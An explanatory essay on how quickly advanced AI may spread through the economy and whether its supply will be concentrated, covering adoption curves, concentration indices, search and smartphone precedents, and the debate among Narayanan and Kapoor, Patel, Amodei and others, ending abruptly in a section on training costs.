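# Will advanced AI spread widely or stay in a few hands? Adoption lags, enterprise deployment and the claim that software disruption cannot be resisted

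## What it means for AI to be widely spread or concentrated

Artificial intelligence (AI) is usually considered a general-purpose technology because, like electricity, it has uses across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. The systems discussed here are mostly large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can then write, answer questions, produce software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Economists, regulators and AI developers disagree about how fast these systems will spread through firms, professions and countries, and about whether many suppliers will offer the most powerful ones or a handful will control them.

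These disagreements tend to mix three questions. The first is how many people and firms use AI, and for how much of what they do. The second is who owns the models, chips and data centres, and so sets the terms of access for everyone else. The third is who receives the gains, which may go to the suppliers' shareholders, the firms that buy AI, their employees or their customers. Everybody in a country could use AI daily and the country could still buy all of it from two companies. Customers might keep most of the benefit or hardly any, depending on how hard those companies competed.

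Control of AI's supply does affect how widely the gains spread. In a briefing for an international forum on AI policy, the research institute Brookings (2026) relays a warning from competition regulators that firms controlling computing power, cloud services, data and distribution may face too little competition to pass on productivity gains. But the link is loose, as older digital markets show.

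### Search engines and smartphones

Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), spent nine months examining internet search. Its final decision, *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* (2025), covers use, supply and gains. Almost all people and businesses in the UK rely on search engines, and Google alone handles between five and ten queries a day per inhabitant. Supply is about as concentrated as it can be without a legal monopoly. Google receives more than 90 percent of queries and Microsoft's Bing less than 5 percent, and no traditional rival has gained materially on Google for at least fifteen years. The CMA estimates that Google's UK search business earned at least £3–4 billion more in 2024 than a normal return on its capital.

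That sum is only part of the gains. Searchers use the service for free, so they keep all of its value to them. Advertisers fund it and recover the cost from their own customers. Over 200,000 UK firms together spent more than £10 billion on Google search advertising in a year. Google's 90 percent share of queries therefore can't be used to estimate its share of the benefit.

If anything, wide use helped Google tighten its hold on supply. DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, described a loop to the CMA in which more users bring better results and more advertisers, the advertisers bring revenue, and Google uses the revenue to buy the default position on more devices, which brings more users. In the United States, a federal court found that Google had unlawfully maintained its search monopoly, in a case about such payments for default positions. The court's remedy left the payments in place, and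 in August the American Antitrust Institute (2026), an advocacy group, asked the appeals court to uphold the finding and prohibit the payments.

Smartphones have two dominant suppliers. Almost every adult in the UK has a smartphone or tablet, the CMA (2025) reported, and 90 to 100 percent of these devices run on Apple's or Google's platform, meaning the operating system, the app store and the browser. In October 2025 the CMA gave both companies "strategic market status", a legal designation that allows it to impose rules on their conduct. Both take a commission of up to 30 percent on purchases inside apps. Much of the money still goes to others, since the UK's app economy supports around 400,000 jobs. The division of money can also change while use and supply stay the same. When US developers won the right to send iPhone users outside Apple's store to pay, the privacy software company Proton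 announced price cuts of up to 30 percent.

### From invention to diffusion

AI comes into use in stages, and claims about its speed often concern different ones. Invention produces a new method or capability. Product development turns it into something people can work with. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to start using the product. Diffusion is the technology's spread through an economy, including the changes in work and rules that this requires. In an example from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, a developer builds a new language model, someone uses the model to power a better legal research tool, and large numbers of law firms then have to be persuaded to adopt the tool.

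In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan divides the last stage further, into early adoption and then adaptation. His example of early adoption is individuals building simple apps with an AI code editor. Adaptation happens when people and institutions reorganize around the technology, and much of it is beyond any single user's power. A lawyer can learn a new tool in a week but cannot rewrite the firm's billing system or the rules on professional liability.

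Adoption usually follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. One explanation is that firms imitate each other. Suppose that each year 2 percent of the firms still without a new technology adopt it on their own initiative, and imitation adds half a percentage point to that rate for every 1 percent of all firms that already have it. Out of 1,000 firms, 20 adopt in the first year. Once half the firms have the technology, the rate is 27 percent, and 135 of the remaining 500 adopt in a year. At 90 percent adoption the rate is 47 percent, but the curve flattens because only 100 firms are left and 47 of them adopt. Early adoption is a poor guide to the final level, because a technology that will stop at 15 percent of firms and one that will reach 95 percent can look much alike in their first years.

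An adoption lag is the time between a technology becoming available and a given share of firms or people using it. The same product can have a short lag to 10 percent and a very long one to 80 percent. Economists who study whole countries instead measure how long a technology takes to first arrive in each country. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, covers 31 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries and puts the average lag at 41 years.

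How widely a technology has spread depends on both when adopters get it and how much they use it, and use differs enormously among adopters. Economists call the first the extensive margin and the second the intensive margin, or more plainly, intensity of use. *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption*, by Comin and Mestieri, uses a cross-country model in which the extensive margin is the date a country adopts a technology and the intensive margin is how many units it adopts relative to the size of its economy.

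Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found that over two centuries poor countries caught up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies but fell further behind in how much they used them. Late arrival explains a significant part of the widening income gap in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use explains the widening in the twentieth. The World Intellectual Property Organization's paper reports a similar split, with developing economies using technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones. Most of this history predates software that a user can open in a browser, so the 41-year lag is weak evidence about AI. The gap between having a technology and using it heavily seems more likely to carry over, because cheap delivery alone does not close it.

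There are already signs that AI can be widely adopted but lightly used. Brookings cites a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in which around 70 percent of firms said they actively use AI, while the executives spent about an hour and a half a week with it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) reports that almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users turned to one on any given day. OpenAI then released GPT-5 with a switch that chooses the model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. A count of ChatGPT's users would have shown neither the low use nor the rise. Narayanan and Kapoor summarize the point as "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that a developer can put a new capability in front of hundreds of millions of people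 overnight, but this doesn't determine what they do with it.

### Measuring concentration

The standard measure of concentration in supply is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each seller's percentage share of the market. If four companies sell AI models and hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many tiny sellers scores close to zero. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so four equal firms would score only 2,500.

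The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* for judging mergers treats a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. A market of five equal firms scores 2,000, which is above the threshold, while a market of six scores 1,667. The threshold is a convention that American authorities set in 1982, raised in 2010 and have since restored. They also consider how much a merger would raise the index. The increase is twice the product of the two firms' percentage shares, so if the sellers with 20 and 10 percent combined, the index would rise by 400 points, four times what the guideline counts as a significant increase.

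The concentration index does not count customers. A market with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent scores 3,000 whether fifty firms buy AI or every firm in the economy does. Nearly everyone in the UK uses search, yet Google's share alone gives that market a score above 8,100. In UK mobile platforms, two firms' joint 90 percent share would add 4,050 even if they split it equally. The index also leaves out profits, so a high score is a reason to ask who keeps the gains, but it does not show who does.

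The result also depends on what counts as part of the market. The CMA based its 90 percent figure on queries to traditional search engines and AI queries that draw on search results, which leaves out many ordinary chatbot conversations. ChatGPT received between one and two billion UK queries in June 2025, while Google's five to ten a day per inhabitant come to roughly 10 to 20 billion a month. Counting every ChatGPT query as a search would have lowered Google's share but left the market highly concentrated. The choice of what to count could matter more for AI models, because suppliers may rank quite differently by revenue, users and text processed.

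"Concentration" can also refer to the industries that buy AI, such as banking or retail. *The Macroeconomics of Artificial Intelligence* (Brynjolfsson and Unger, 2023) describes a future in which only the largest firms use AI intensively and grow even larger as a result. That could happen with dozens of competing AI suppliers, and a market with only three suppliers could still serve small and large firms on the same terms.

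### How AI reaches its users

A single index for "AI" would mean little, because AI reaches its users through several layers of markets. Suppose a solicitor asks a research tool about a clause in a lease. The tool is an application built by a software company, and it passes the question to a language model trained by a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The model runs on servers in a data centre that may belong to a separate cloud company. The servers depend on specialised chips, which one company typically designs and another manufactures. Part of the solicitor's subscription fee goes to each layer. Hundreds of competing legal applications may therefore depend on three or four models and even fewer chip suppliers. Some companies also operate in several layers. Google, for example, designs chips, runs data centres, trains models and sells applications.

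A developer's control over its model depends on what it does with the weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers or a partner's and sells access as a service. Customers send requests over the internet and usually pay by the amount of text. The developer can raise the price, alter the model or cut a customer off. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies, and where the licence allows it, rival cloud companies can offer the same model and compete on price. People often call such models open source, though many developers release the weights without the training data or training code.

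Brynjolfsson and Unger, writing in December 2023, saw freely available models such as Meta's LLaMA as the route to a less concentrated economy, because small businesses would get tools they could never afford to build. They weighed this against the cost of development. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had cost more than $100 million to train and about $700,000 a day to run, and they expected later models to cost billions. Open weights only partly solve this problem, because anyone who downloads a model still needs chips and electricity to run it, and still depends on some developer to pay for the next one and give it away.

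### Two views of what sets the pace

A public dispute in August 2026 over whether AI should be concentrated or distributed was about supply. The two main views of how fast AI will spread are about use, and either could be right however many suppliers there are.

The overwhelming-force thesis is that once software is far better and cheaper than what it replaces, competition defeats the firms, professions and regulators that resist it. Those who refuse the software lose business to those who use it, until they adopt it or disappear. The name is a label for a family of arguments, not any one author's phrase.

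Narayanan and Kapoor defend the rival view that obstacles to adoption determine how quickly AI has an effect. Procurement, security review, old systems, retraining, liability, law and habit all delay the use of technology that already works. On this view, better models do not remove these obstacles, so AI's effects arrive gradually even if its capabilities advance fast.

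## Arguments about how fast powerful AI will spread

One view is that obstacles to adoption determine how fast powerful AI spreads, and in its strongest form, that AI will take decades to change the economy. A rival view is that AI would spread almost immediately if it were capable enough, so slow adoption is a sign that the models aren't good enough yet. Another is that the obstacles are real but competition will overcome them within a few years.

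### Separate clocks for models, products and adoption

The case for decades comes from an essay that Narayanan and Kapoor published in April 2025. They argue roughly as follows:

1. AI changes the economy when people use it. A better model matters little until someone builds it into a product and organisations change how they work.
2. Each of these stages runs at its own speed, and a better model does not remove the limits on the later ones.
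3. Where mistakes are costly, safety slows both the development of products and their adoption, often through regulation.
4. Elsewhere, people and institutions still change slowly, as they did with electricity, computers and the internet, so the full effects will take decades.

Few people dispute the first premise. In their reply to critics, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call the core of their thesis a very weak claim, almost a tautology to anyone who already thinks about technology this way. The conclusion that AI will take decades to spread comes from the other three premises.

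Their main evidence on serious mistakes is a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or which children are at risk of maltreatment. Most of these systems use a decades-old technique, simple statistical models with a few hand-picked variables, partly because it is hard to foresee how a complex model will fail. A sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly learned to detect sepsis that doctors had already spotted.

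The sepsis tool is weaker evidence of slow adoption than it looks, because it did not work. Hospitals had also started using it before anyone found this out, so concern for safety didn't slow its adoption much. Self-driving cars have a similar weakness as evidence, because most of the delay was in developing the product, not adopting it. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast them with AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself for a few hours. The cars took over two decades, because each round of improvement needed data from real roads and safety limited how fast developers could expand the driving. This does support a related point in the essay, that developers learn from use, so slow adoption also slows product development. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, and developers may have to repeat the learning in each sector or even each firm.

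The evidence shows that people used AI lightly for ordinary work. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Personal computers had reached just 20 percent of adults three years after their mass-market launch. However, they were expensive, and their owners may have used them for many more hours. According to the reply to critics, ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but had apparently reached only 200 million a year later. These figures are old and come from a time when the models were much worse, but they show that people signed up faster than they changed how they worked.

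Critics have mostly challenged the second premise. Scott Alexander is a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development and soon far surpasses humans. He was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed such self-improvement. They replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the important bottlenecks lie outside AI systems, so a better technical design cannot remove them. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though everyone can see the drawbacks. They also conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself, and that they would then probably be completely wrong rather than slightly wrong.

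*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a gradual start does not make AI continuous with past technologies. That seems right, since every S-curve starts gradually, including those that later become very steep. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay that criticizes the assumptions behind the decades forecast, raises a more specific doubt. People had to restructure jobs around earlier technologies, but AI might adapt itself to the job. If a model can rewrite the old software it has to connect to, answer the security team's questions and teach the staff, better models speed up adoption. The second premise would then hold only for steps that neither the supplier nor the user can take alone, such as changing a law.

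### Delay as a sign of missing capability

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, dismisses slow diffusion as "cope", an excuse for models that can't yet do most valuable work. Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, argues from the labour market:

1. Firms hire people all the time, at great expense and some risk, and get useful work from them.
2. An AI with the abilities of a skilled employee would be easier to take on than a person.
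3. Firms are not taking on AI on anything like that scale.
4. So AI lacks abilities that skilled employees have.

The second premise rests on two advantages AI would have. An AI could read all of a firm's messages and files in minutes. It would also reduce the risk in hiring, which is much like a lemons market, where buyers can't tell good from bad before they pay, as with used cars. A firm that had vetted one AI could run as many copies as it liked without taking that risk again. Patel also borrows a comparison from Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of future AI, who points out that skilled and enterprising immigrants fit into an economy immediately. An AI that could do what they do would fit in too.

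In *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, Byrnes defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do on its own what ambitious adults do, including founding and running companies, doing research and learning new skills. He says that it does not exist yet, so his comparison is a forecast about a future system, whereas Patel uses the comparison to draw a conclusion about present ones. Patel thinks present systems lack the ability to learn on the job. At a dinner, a biologist told Patel that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was really a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel argues that nobody will build a training process for the way one lab prepares its slides, and then another for the lab's next small task, but an employee picks these things up while working.

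Some evidence on how economies absorb skilled immigrants comes from a paper by Kwon, Lee and Monras, quoted in *Roundup #86*, an issue of an economics newsletter. The paper studies an American programme that lets international students work after they graduate. In 2016 the government let science and engineering graduates work for longer. More skilled immigrants then worked in the affected areas, and both the number of firms and the demand for skilled natives rose. This fits the first premise. But these graduates needed a rule change to work for longer, and they already had qualifications that local employers understood. A skilled immigrant doctor who lacks a local licence can wait years to practise.

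An AI differs from a new employee in other ways that matter to a cautious firm. A firm hiring a person can rely on an existing salary budget, a standard contract and employment law, and the person can sign documents and be held responsible for them. Because an AI could read every file in minutes, security teams would want to review it before giving it access. Identical copies of an AI also share its flaws, so a bad model can make the same mistake in a thousand jobs, while a bad hire affects only one. These differences don't show that the delay would last decades, but they make the second premise doubtful even for a very capable AI.

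Patel also argues from revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he thought AI companies would earn about 10,000 times more than they did if their models were as capable as those workers. But revenue depends on price as well as use. If an AI could do a $50,000 job with $500 of computing and its supplier charged only that much, the supplier could take over every such job and still collect only 1 percent of the wages. Price alone could then explain a factor of 100. Patel expects competition between AI companies to stay fierce, which would keep prices low. Procurement would still have to explain the remaining factor of 100, which is a lot.

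Failed trials also don't show whether adoption is slow because of organisational friction or because the technology is limited. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that a large share of promising AI projects never reach full production because their developers underestimate procurement rules, compliance and conflicting incentives. These obstacles look like friction, since the technology worked in the trial. The same account also describes systems that work in one setting and fail in another. That seems to be a limit of the technology, because a competent employee who moved to a different office would adapt. An organisation that abandons such a project may be reacting to both problems.

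### Competition and the people inside who want AI

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts that organisations resist new technology but thinks that competition limits how long they can. He described how this works in a 2024 podcast with Lex Fridman, in *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, and discussed the length of the delay in February 2026 with Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. His argument runs:

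1. In most large organisations a few people see early what AI can do, but they can't move the rest by themselves.
2. Some rival adopts it first and succeeds.
3. The few can now point to the rival, and fear of losing out overcomes inertia.
4. Legal review, security checks and training still take time, so use trails capability by years, though not by decades.

His example is a bank whose staff warn that a hedge fund is already using the technology and will take their business. He argues that such barriers seem permanent for a while and then fall "gradually and then all at once". In 2024 he said his instinct was that the whole process would take five or ten years, not 50 or 100.

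By 2026 Amodei was describing two fast exponential curves, one for what the models can do and one for their spread through the economy. Individual developers and start-ups took up Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, many months before a large food company would. At a company that size, lawyers and security staff have to approve the tool, executives have to justify spending perhaps $50 million, and managers have to plan a rollout to 3,000 developers. Some companies were shortening their usual procurement process because the product was so useful. When Patel raised the hiring comparison, Amodei replied that diffusion delays are real and don't come only from the limits of the models.

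He applied this to a future system he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning millions of AI copies that each match or exceed Nobel Prize winners. He thought it could arrive within one to three years, and that trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years later. He allowed for a lag of up to five years but doubted it would take that long. This claim is narrower than the one from 2024, because revenue can arrive well before hospitals or governments have reorganised.

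Amodei sells AI to businesses, so he has an interest in persuading them that their rivals are about to adopt it, and his spending is better evidence of what he believes than his statements are. Anthropic has to reserve computing power a year or two ahead. With revenue growing about tenfold a year, he could have planned for $1 trillion in annual revenue by the end of 2027. He told Patel that if he bought that much computing power and revenue came to only $800 billion, the company would go bankrupt, so he bought less. This caution suggests that he doesn't expect AI to spread instantly, though he would hardly be buying computing power at all if he expected it to take decades.

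Fear of rivals drives adoption only when organisations can see a rival succeeding and their customers are free to leave. A tax authority has no such rival. Amodei suggests that fear of China pushes governments to adopt AI in the same way, which may be true in defence and intelligence but is hard to imagine in a planning office. Fear of rivals can also lead companies to adopt AI without using it much. For example, a board that wants to say the company has AI can buy 10,000 licences without changing how anyone works.

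### Replacement by new firms

The overwhelming-force thesis is strongest when it doesn't depend on persuading anyone to adopt AI. Suppose every established law firm refuses to use AI for contracts. A new firm, with no old software to connect and no senior partners to win over, offers the same work at a third of the price, and clients gradually leave the old firms. Ten years later AI drafts most contracts, although none of the old firms has changed its policy. Their internal obstacles determine which firms do the work but don't prevent AI from spreading.

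In reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *Lab vs. Life* mentions that nimble start-ups, lightly regulated countries or companies that ignore rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, might outcompete cautious organisations. A blog post, *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), makes the same argument against the trading firm Citadel Securities, which had argued that AI adoption would follow an S-curve and level off because integration is costly and regulation catches up. The post accepts this for existing firms but questions whether the slow ones would survive if the productivity gap were large enough.

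It also explains how measures of AI adoption could mislead. If five of an industry's 100 firms rely heavily on AI and hold 40 percent of sales, a survey that counts firms would find 5 percent heavy use, while one that weights them by sales would find 40 percent. Counts of workers could mislead in the same way, since the new firms may employ very few people.

How fast entrants replace incumbents depends on how quickly customers switch. If entrants start with 1 percent of the market, the ratio of their share to the incumbents' is 1 to 99, and they reach 50 percent when that ratio has grown 99-fold. This takes about 11 years (ln 99 / ln 1.5) if the ratio grows by half each year, and about 4 years (ln 99 / ln 3) if it triples each year.

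| Year | Entrants' share if the ratio grows by half each year | Entrants' share if the ratio triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 2% | 8% |
| 4 | 5% | 45% |
| 6 | 10% | 88% |
| 8 | 21% | 99% |
| 10 | 37% | over 99% |
| 12 | 57% | over 99% |

The entrants overwhelm the incumbents in both columns, but the slower case gives the incumbents much more time to respond. They still have 90 percent of the market after six years, and in that time they could adopt the technology, buy the entrants or lobby for protection. The columns also start when the entrants already have 1 percent of the market. Growing from 0.1 to 1 percent would add nearly six years at the slower rate and about two at the faster one. Someone who thinks incumbents cannot resist disruption and someone who expects long delays could therefore agree on the outcome and disagree only about the growth rate.

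A lower price alone doesn't determine that rate. Entrants need capital, staff and customers' trust, and incumbents hold complementary assets such as client records and distribution. A new hospital or bank avoids the incumbents' committees but still needs a licence from the same regulator. *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* itself notes that very productive and much less productive firms coexist in the same industry. Competition evidently often takes a long time to remove the less productive firms, even when the gap is wide. However, incumbents that see a serious threat may adopt AI to survive, so a small number of failed firms would not prove that the pressure was weak.

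Replacement says nothing about control of the technology, since the new firms could all buy their AI from the same three companies.

### Adoption curves and switching costs

The entrants' share in the table follows a logistic curve, the simplest S-curve. Its formula is

s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where s is the share at time t, m is the moment when the share reaches half, and r sets how steep the curve is. The ratio of adopters to non-adopters, s / (1 − s), then equals e^(r(t − m)), so it grows by the same factor each year. At 10 percent adoption the ratio is 1/9, and at 90 percent it is 9. It has to grow 81-fold in between, which takes ln 81 / r years, or about 4.4 / r.

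For the entrants, r is the logarithm of the factor by which the ratio grows each year, so it is 0.41 if the ratio grows by half and 1.10 if it triples. Going from 10 to 90 percent takes about 11 years in the first case and 4 in the second. Imitation among existing firms produces a curve of the same shape. If imitation is as strong as in the earlier example of 1,000 firms, and no firm adopts on its own initiative, r is 0.5 and the climb takes about nine years. Readers therefore can't tell from the curve alone whether firms are learning from each other or replacing each other.

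Under the formula, a rise from 10 to 90 percent in 30 years requires an r of about 0.15, and the same rise in five years requires about 0.88. While the share is still tiny, it grows by roughly 16 percent a year in the first case and more than doubles each year in the second. Early growth can therefore show which path adoption is on only if r stays constant, and r may fall because early adopters tend to be the firms with the most to gain and the least to reorganize.

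A threshold model accounts for these differences between firms. Each firm adopts when the gain it expects exceeds its cost of switching. A two-person design studio might spend $1,000 to switch, while an insurer with 40 years of old software might spend many millions. If gains are proportional to revenue, when a firm adopts depends on its switching cost relative to its revenue. As gains rise, they exceed more firms' thresholds, and if most thresholds cluster around a middle value, adoption follows an S-curve even if firms don't imitate each other.

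If the gain grows by half each year, a firm whose relative switching cost is ten times that of the earliest adopter will adopt 5.7 years later. If the gain doubles each year, the delay is 3.3 years. This is a simple version of the overwhelming-force thesis, because steady improvement eventually exceeds any finite cost. When improvement stops, adoption stops at the share of firms whose cost is below the gain. A legal ban differs from a cost because no gain is large enough to overcome it while it remains law and officials enforce it.

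Rising gains can also be a reason to wait. Suppose a firm plans over five years and switching to AI costs $100,000. Today's model would save it $40,000 a year, and next year's would save $80,000. If the firm adopts now and keeps the same model, it saves $200,000 and nets $100,000, so it has passed its threshold for adopting. But if it waits a year, it saves $320,000 over the remaining four years and nets $220,000. Adopting now and upgrading next year would net $160,000 if the firm had to pay the full switching cost again, which is still worse than waiting. If the upgrade cost only $20,000, the firm would net $240,000 and should adopt now.

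In this example, starting now beats waiting only if the later upgrade costs less than the first year's savings of $40,000. Faster progress can therefore delay adoption where each new model means redoing the integration. There is little reason to wait for a better chatbot or programming tool, because the supplier often swaps in the new model without any work by the user. A bank that must validate every model before using it in loan decisions has more reason to wait. Competition weakens the case for waiting, because a firm may lose customers during the year it waits.

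### Productivity dips and slow steps

Even after a firm adopts AI, its productivity can fall before it rises. Suppose 100 employees produce 100 units a year, and the firm moves ten of them to redesigning its procedures. Output drops to 90 with the same payroll. Two years later, the new procedures let all 100 employees together produce 120 units a year. A graph of the firm's productivity over time would be shaped like a J.

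The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained the J-curve as the result of investment that official statistics leave out. The ten employees were producing new procedures and skills, which are a kind of investment, but national accounts mostly don't record them as output. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are investing and too high later, when they benefit from an asset that the accounts never counted. The Diff, a newsletter on finance and technology, describes diffusion as a stack of such J-curves and argues that the willingness of people, institutions and capital markets to bear the dips limits how fast the economy can grow. This explanation can be used to excuse any disappointing figure, so it is convincing only where firms really are spending time and money on reorganising.

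The classic precedent is the electrification of factories, which Narayanan and Kapoor take from the economic historian Paul David. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors and generators were widespread, but their benefits did not show up in productivity statistics. Factory owners who installed electric power saved little by it. The large gains came when they redesigned the whole factory around the production line. This required new buildings, new ways of controlling the process, workers with more autonomy, and different hiring and training. Industries found out what worked by trial and error.

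The history of electrification counts against the replacement argument. New manufacturers could build their factories from scratch, yet the gains still took decades. Entrants don't have to tear out an old arrangement, but someone still has to discover the new one. This precedent is weaker for work done entirely on computers, where trial and error should be much quicker. A software company can try a new way of organising its teams and drop it within a month, without having to construct a new building. In hospitals, trial and error may be no quicker than it was in factories.

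Gains also depend on the steps that AI does not speed up. If AI does a fraction p of a job instantly and the rest takes as long as before, output can rise by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − p). The economist Luis Garicano told the podcast host Mounk that a radiologist spends only 30 percent of working time looking at scans. If AI read scans instantly and perfectly, each radiologist could handle at most 43 percent more patients.

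In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said it was completely obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training them. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan says this doesn't seem to be because anyone has identified a capability at which radiologists outperform AI, and suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. Patel could argue instead that if 70 percent of the job lies outside the scans, AI may be unable to do most of it. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing how well AI does the other 70 percent, which a test of scan reading can't measure.

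The steps that slow work down may also be the ones that earlier technology did least to speed up. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they repeatedly find that AI speeds up parts of the work that were not the bottleneck, because earlier software had already captured most of the gains in those parts. Amodei made a similar point about medicine to Patel. Covid vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone, and after 50 years of polio vaccine, health workers are still trying to eradicate the disease in the most remote places. Even if an AI designed a perfect drug in an afternoon, the drug would still need trials, regulatory approval and manufacturing.

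But the same formula allows for a late acceleration. When AI can do half of a job, output can at most double. At 90 percent it can rise tenfold, and at 99 percent a hundredfold. Automating the last few tasks raises this limit more than automating all the earlier ones, so years of modest gains do not rule out a sudden jump. Patel expects something like this, with disappointing results until models match the best human experts and possibly explosive effects after that.

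### Where the predictions differ

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a large jump in what models can do will not produce a similar jump in use. Medical, legal and financial decisions will stay under close human control for many years after AI has become better at the underlying tasks. More and more human work will consist of telling AI what to do and checking what it does. If, over a few years, firms handed such decisions to AI soon after a better model appeared, without any prior change in law or organisation, that would be strong evidence against their view.

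If Patel and Byrnes are right, removing obstacles to adoption should achieve little for now. Even if a firm simplified its procurement and trained all its staff, the models would still be unable to learn the job. Once they could, spending should rise steeply even without these changes. Patel expected AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work, and in December 2025 he thought human-level learning on the job might be another five to ten years away.

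Amodei's account implies that start-ups will adopt each product months before large companies do, and that large companies will adopt it once a rival has. If the industry's revenue were still far below a trillion dollars more than five years after models clearly matched Nobel Prize winners across most fields, he would have been wrong about diffusion, and Narayanan and Kapoor's view would look much stronger.

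If new firms that use AI were replacing established ones, AI users' share of sales would rise much faster than their share of firms. Established firms would shrink or close without ever adopting AI. AI should also spread faster in markets that anyone can enter than in licensed markets where the work is just as easy to automate. If it spread at the same speed in both, new entrants would not be driving its spread.

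## Arguments about who will control AI

In August 2026 a public argument began over whether a few organisations should hold the most powerful AI. Gavin Baker, who manages the investment firm Atreides, repeated a secondhand remark on the *All-In* podcast. He said several people he trusted had told him that Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic employee, called it "completely false". Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?* quotes Baker thanking Douglas for setting the record straight, but adding that serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some version of the remark and believed it. David Sacks, a co-host of the podcast and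 formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, pointed out that Amodei's own reply did not mention the remark.

Baker argued that there are only two responses to dangerous AI, TechFeed reports. One is to leave it to a few companies and politicians because it is too dangerous to spread. The other is to spread it as widely as possible because it is too dangerous to concentrate. Baker preferred the second, on the grounds that absolute power has rarely been used kindly. Sacks agreed, writing that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize". Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, compared AI to the printing press and said that societies need a variety of AI systems for the same reason they need a variety of media.

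Amodei called this a false choice, because well-designed rules can limit the most powerful companies and leave smaller ones alone. He also wrote that, whatever governments do, AI is "*structurally* a technology that tends to concentrate power". He attributed this to the scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve as developers use more computing power on them. He thought open-weight models help a little but mostly shift power to whoever has the most compute.

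Baker was arguing about what ought to happen, while Amodei's last claim was a prediction. Both could be right, since AI could end up in a few hands even if that is too dangerous. LeCun may not disagree with Amodei about the number of suppliers. He expects a few open-source platforms to dominate, much as Linux dominates computing infrastructure, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. He wants many different assistants built on an open foundation, so that no single company decides what everyone's assistant tells them.

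### Open weights and the owners of compute

In November, LeCun was still accusing Amodei of exaggerating the dangers so that governments would ban open models. Amodei had already said in a July statement that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. Anthropic published the statement after many technology companies had signed a letter supporting open weights. In it, he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, since they cost nothing beyond the compute needed to run them. He worried about capable ones because nobody can monitor or withdraw them after release. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also wanted limits on chip sales to China and action against industrial-scale distillation, the training of models on a stronger model's outputs.

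Critics see a commercial motive, because two of these measures would slow Anthropic's rivals. Amodei answers that the rules he supports exempt small developers. California's SB 53, for example, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. That protects start-ups, but it offers little protection to a developer of open models that has nearly caught up with the frontier, the kind of rival that puts the most pressure on Anthropic's prices. How much the tests would slow such a developer depends on what they cost and how long they take, which the published proposals leave fairly open.

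Anthropic's own position illustrates Amodei's point about compute. The newsletter CO/AI's *The Highlander Doesn't Own the Highlands* points out that Anthropic rents 220,000 Nvidia chips from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, and that either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice. SpaceX owns xAI, which develops the rival model Grok. So a company with one of the best models can depend on a competitor for its chips. SpaceX would lose $15 billion a year by cancelling, which gives Anthropic some protection, though less if other developers wanted the same chips.

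### Training costs and returns to scale

The simplest reason to expect few suppliers is that training a model costs the same however many people use it. If training costs $10 billion, a developer with 100 million customers has to recover $100 from each, while one with 5 million has to recover $2,000. The smaller developer must charge more for the same model, train a cheaper one, or lose money.

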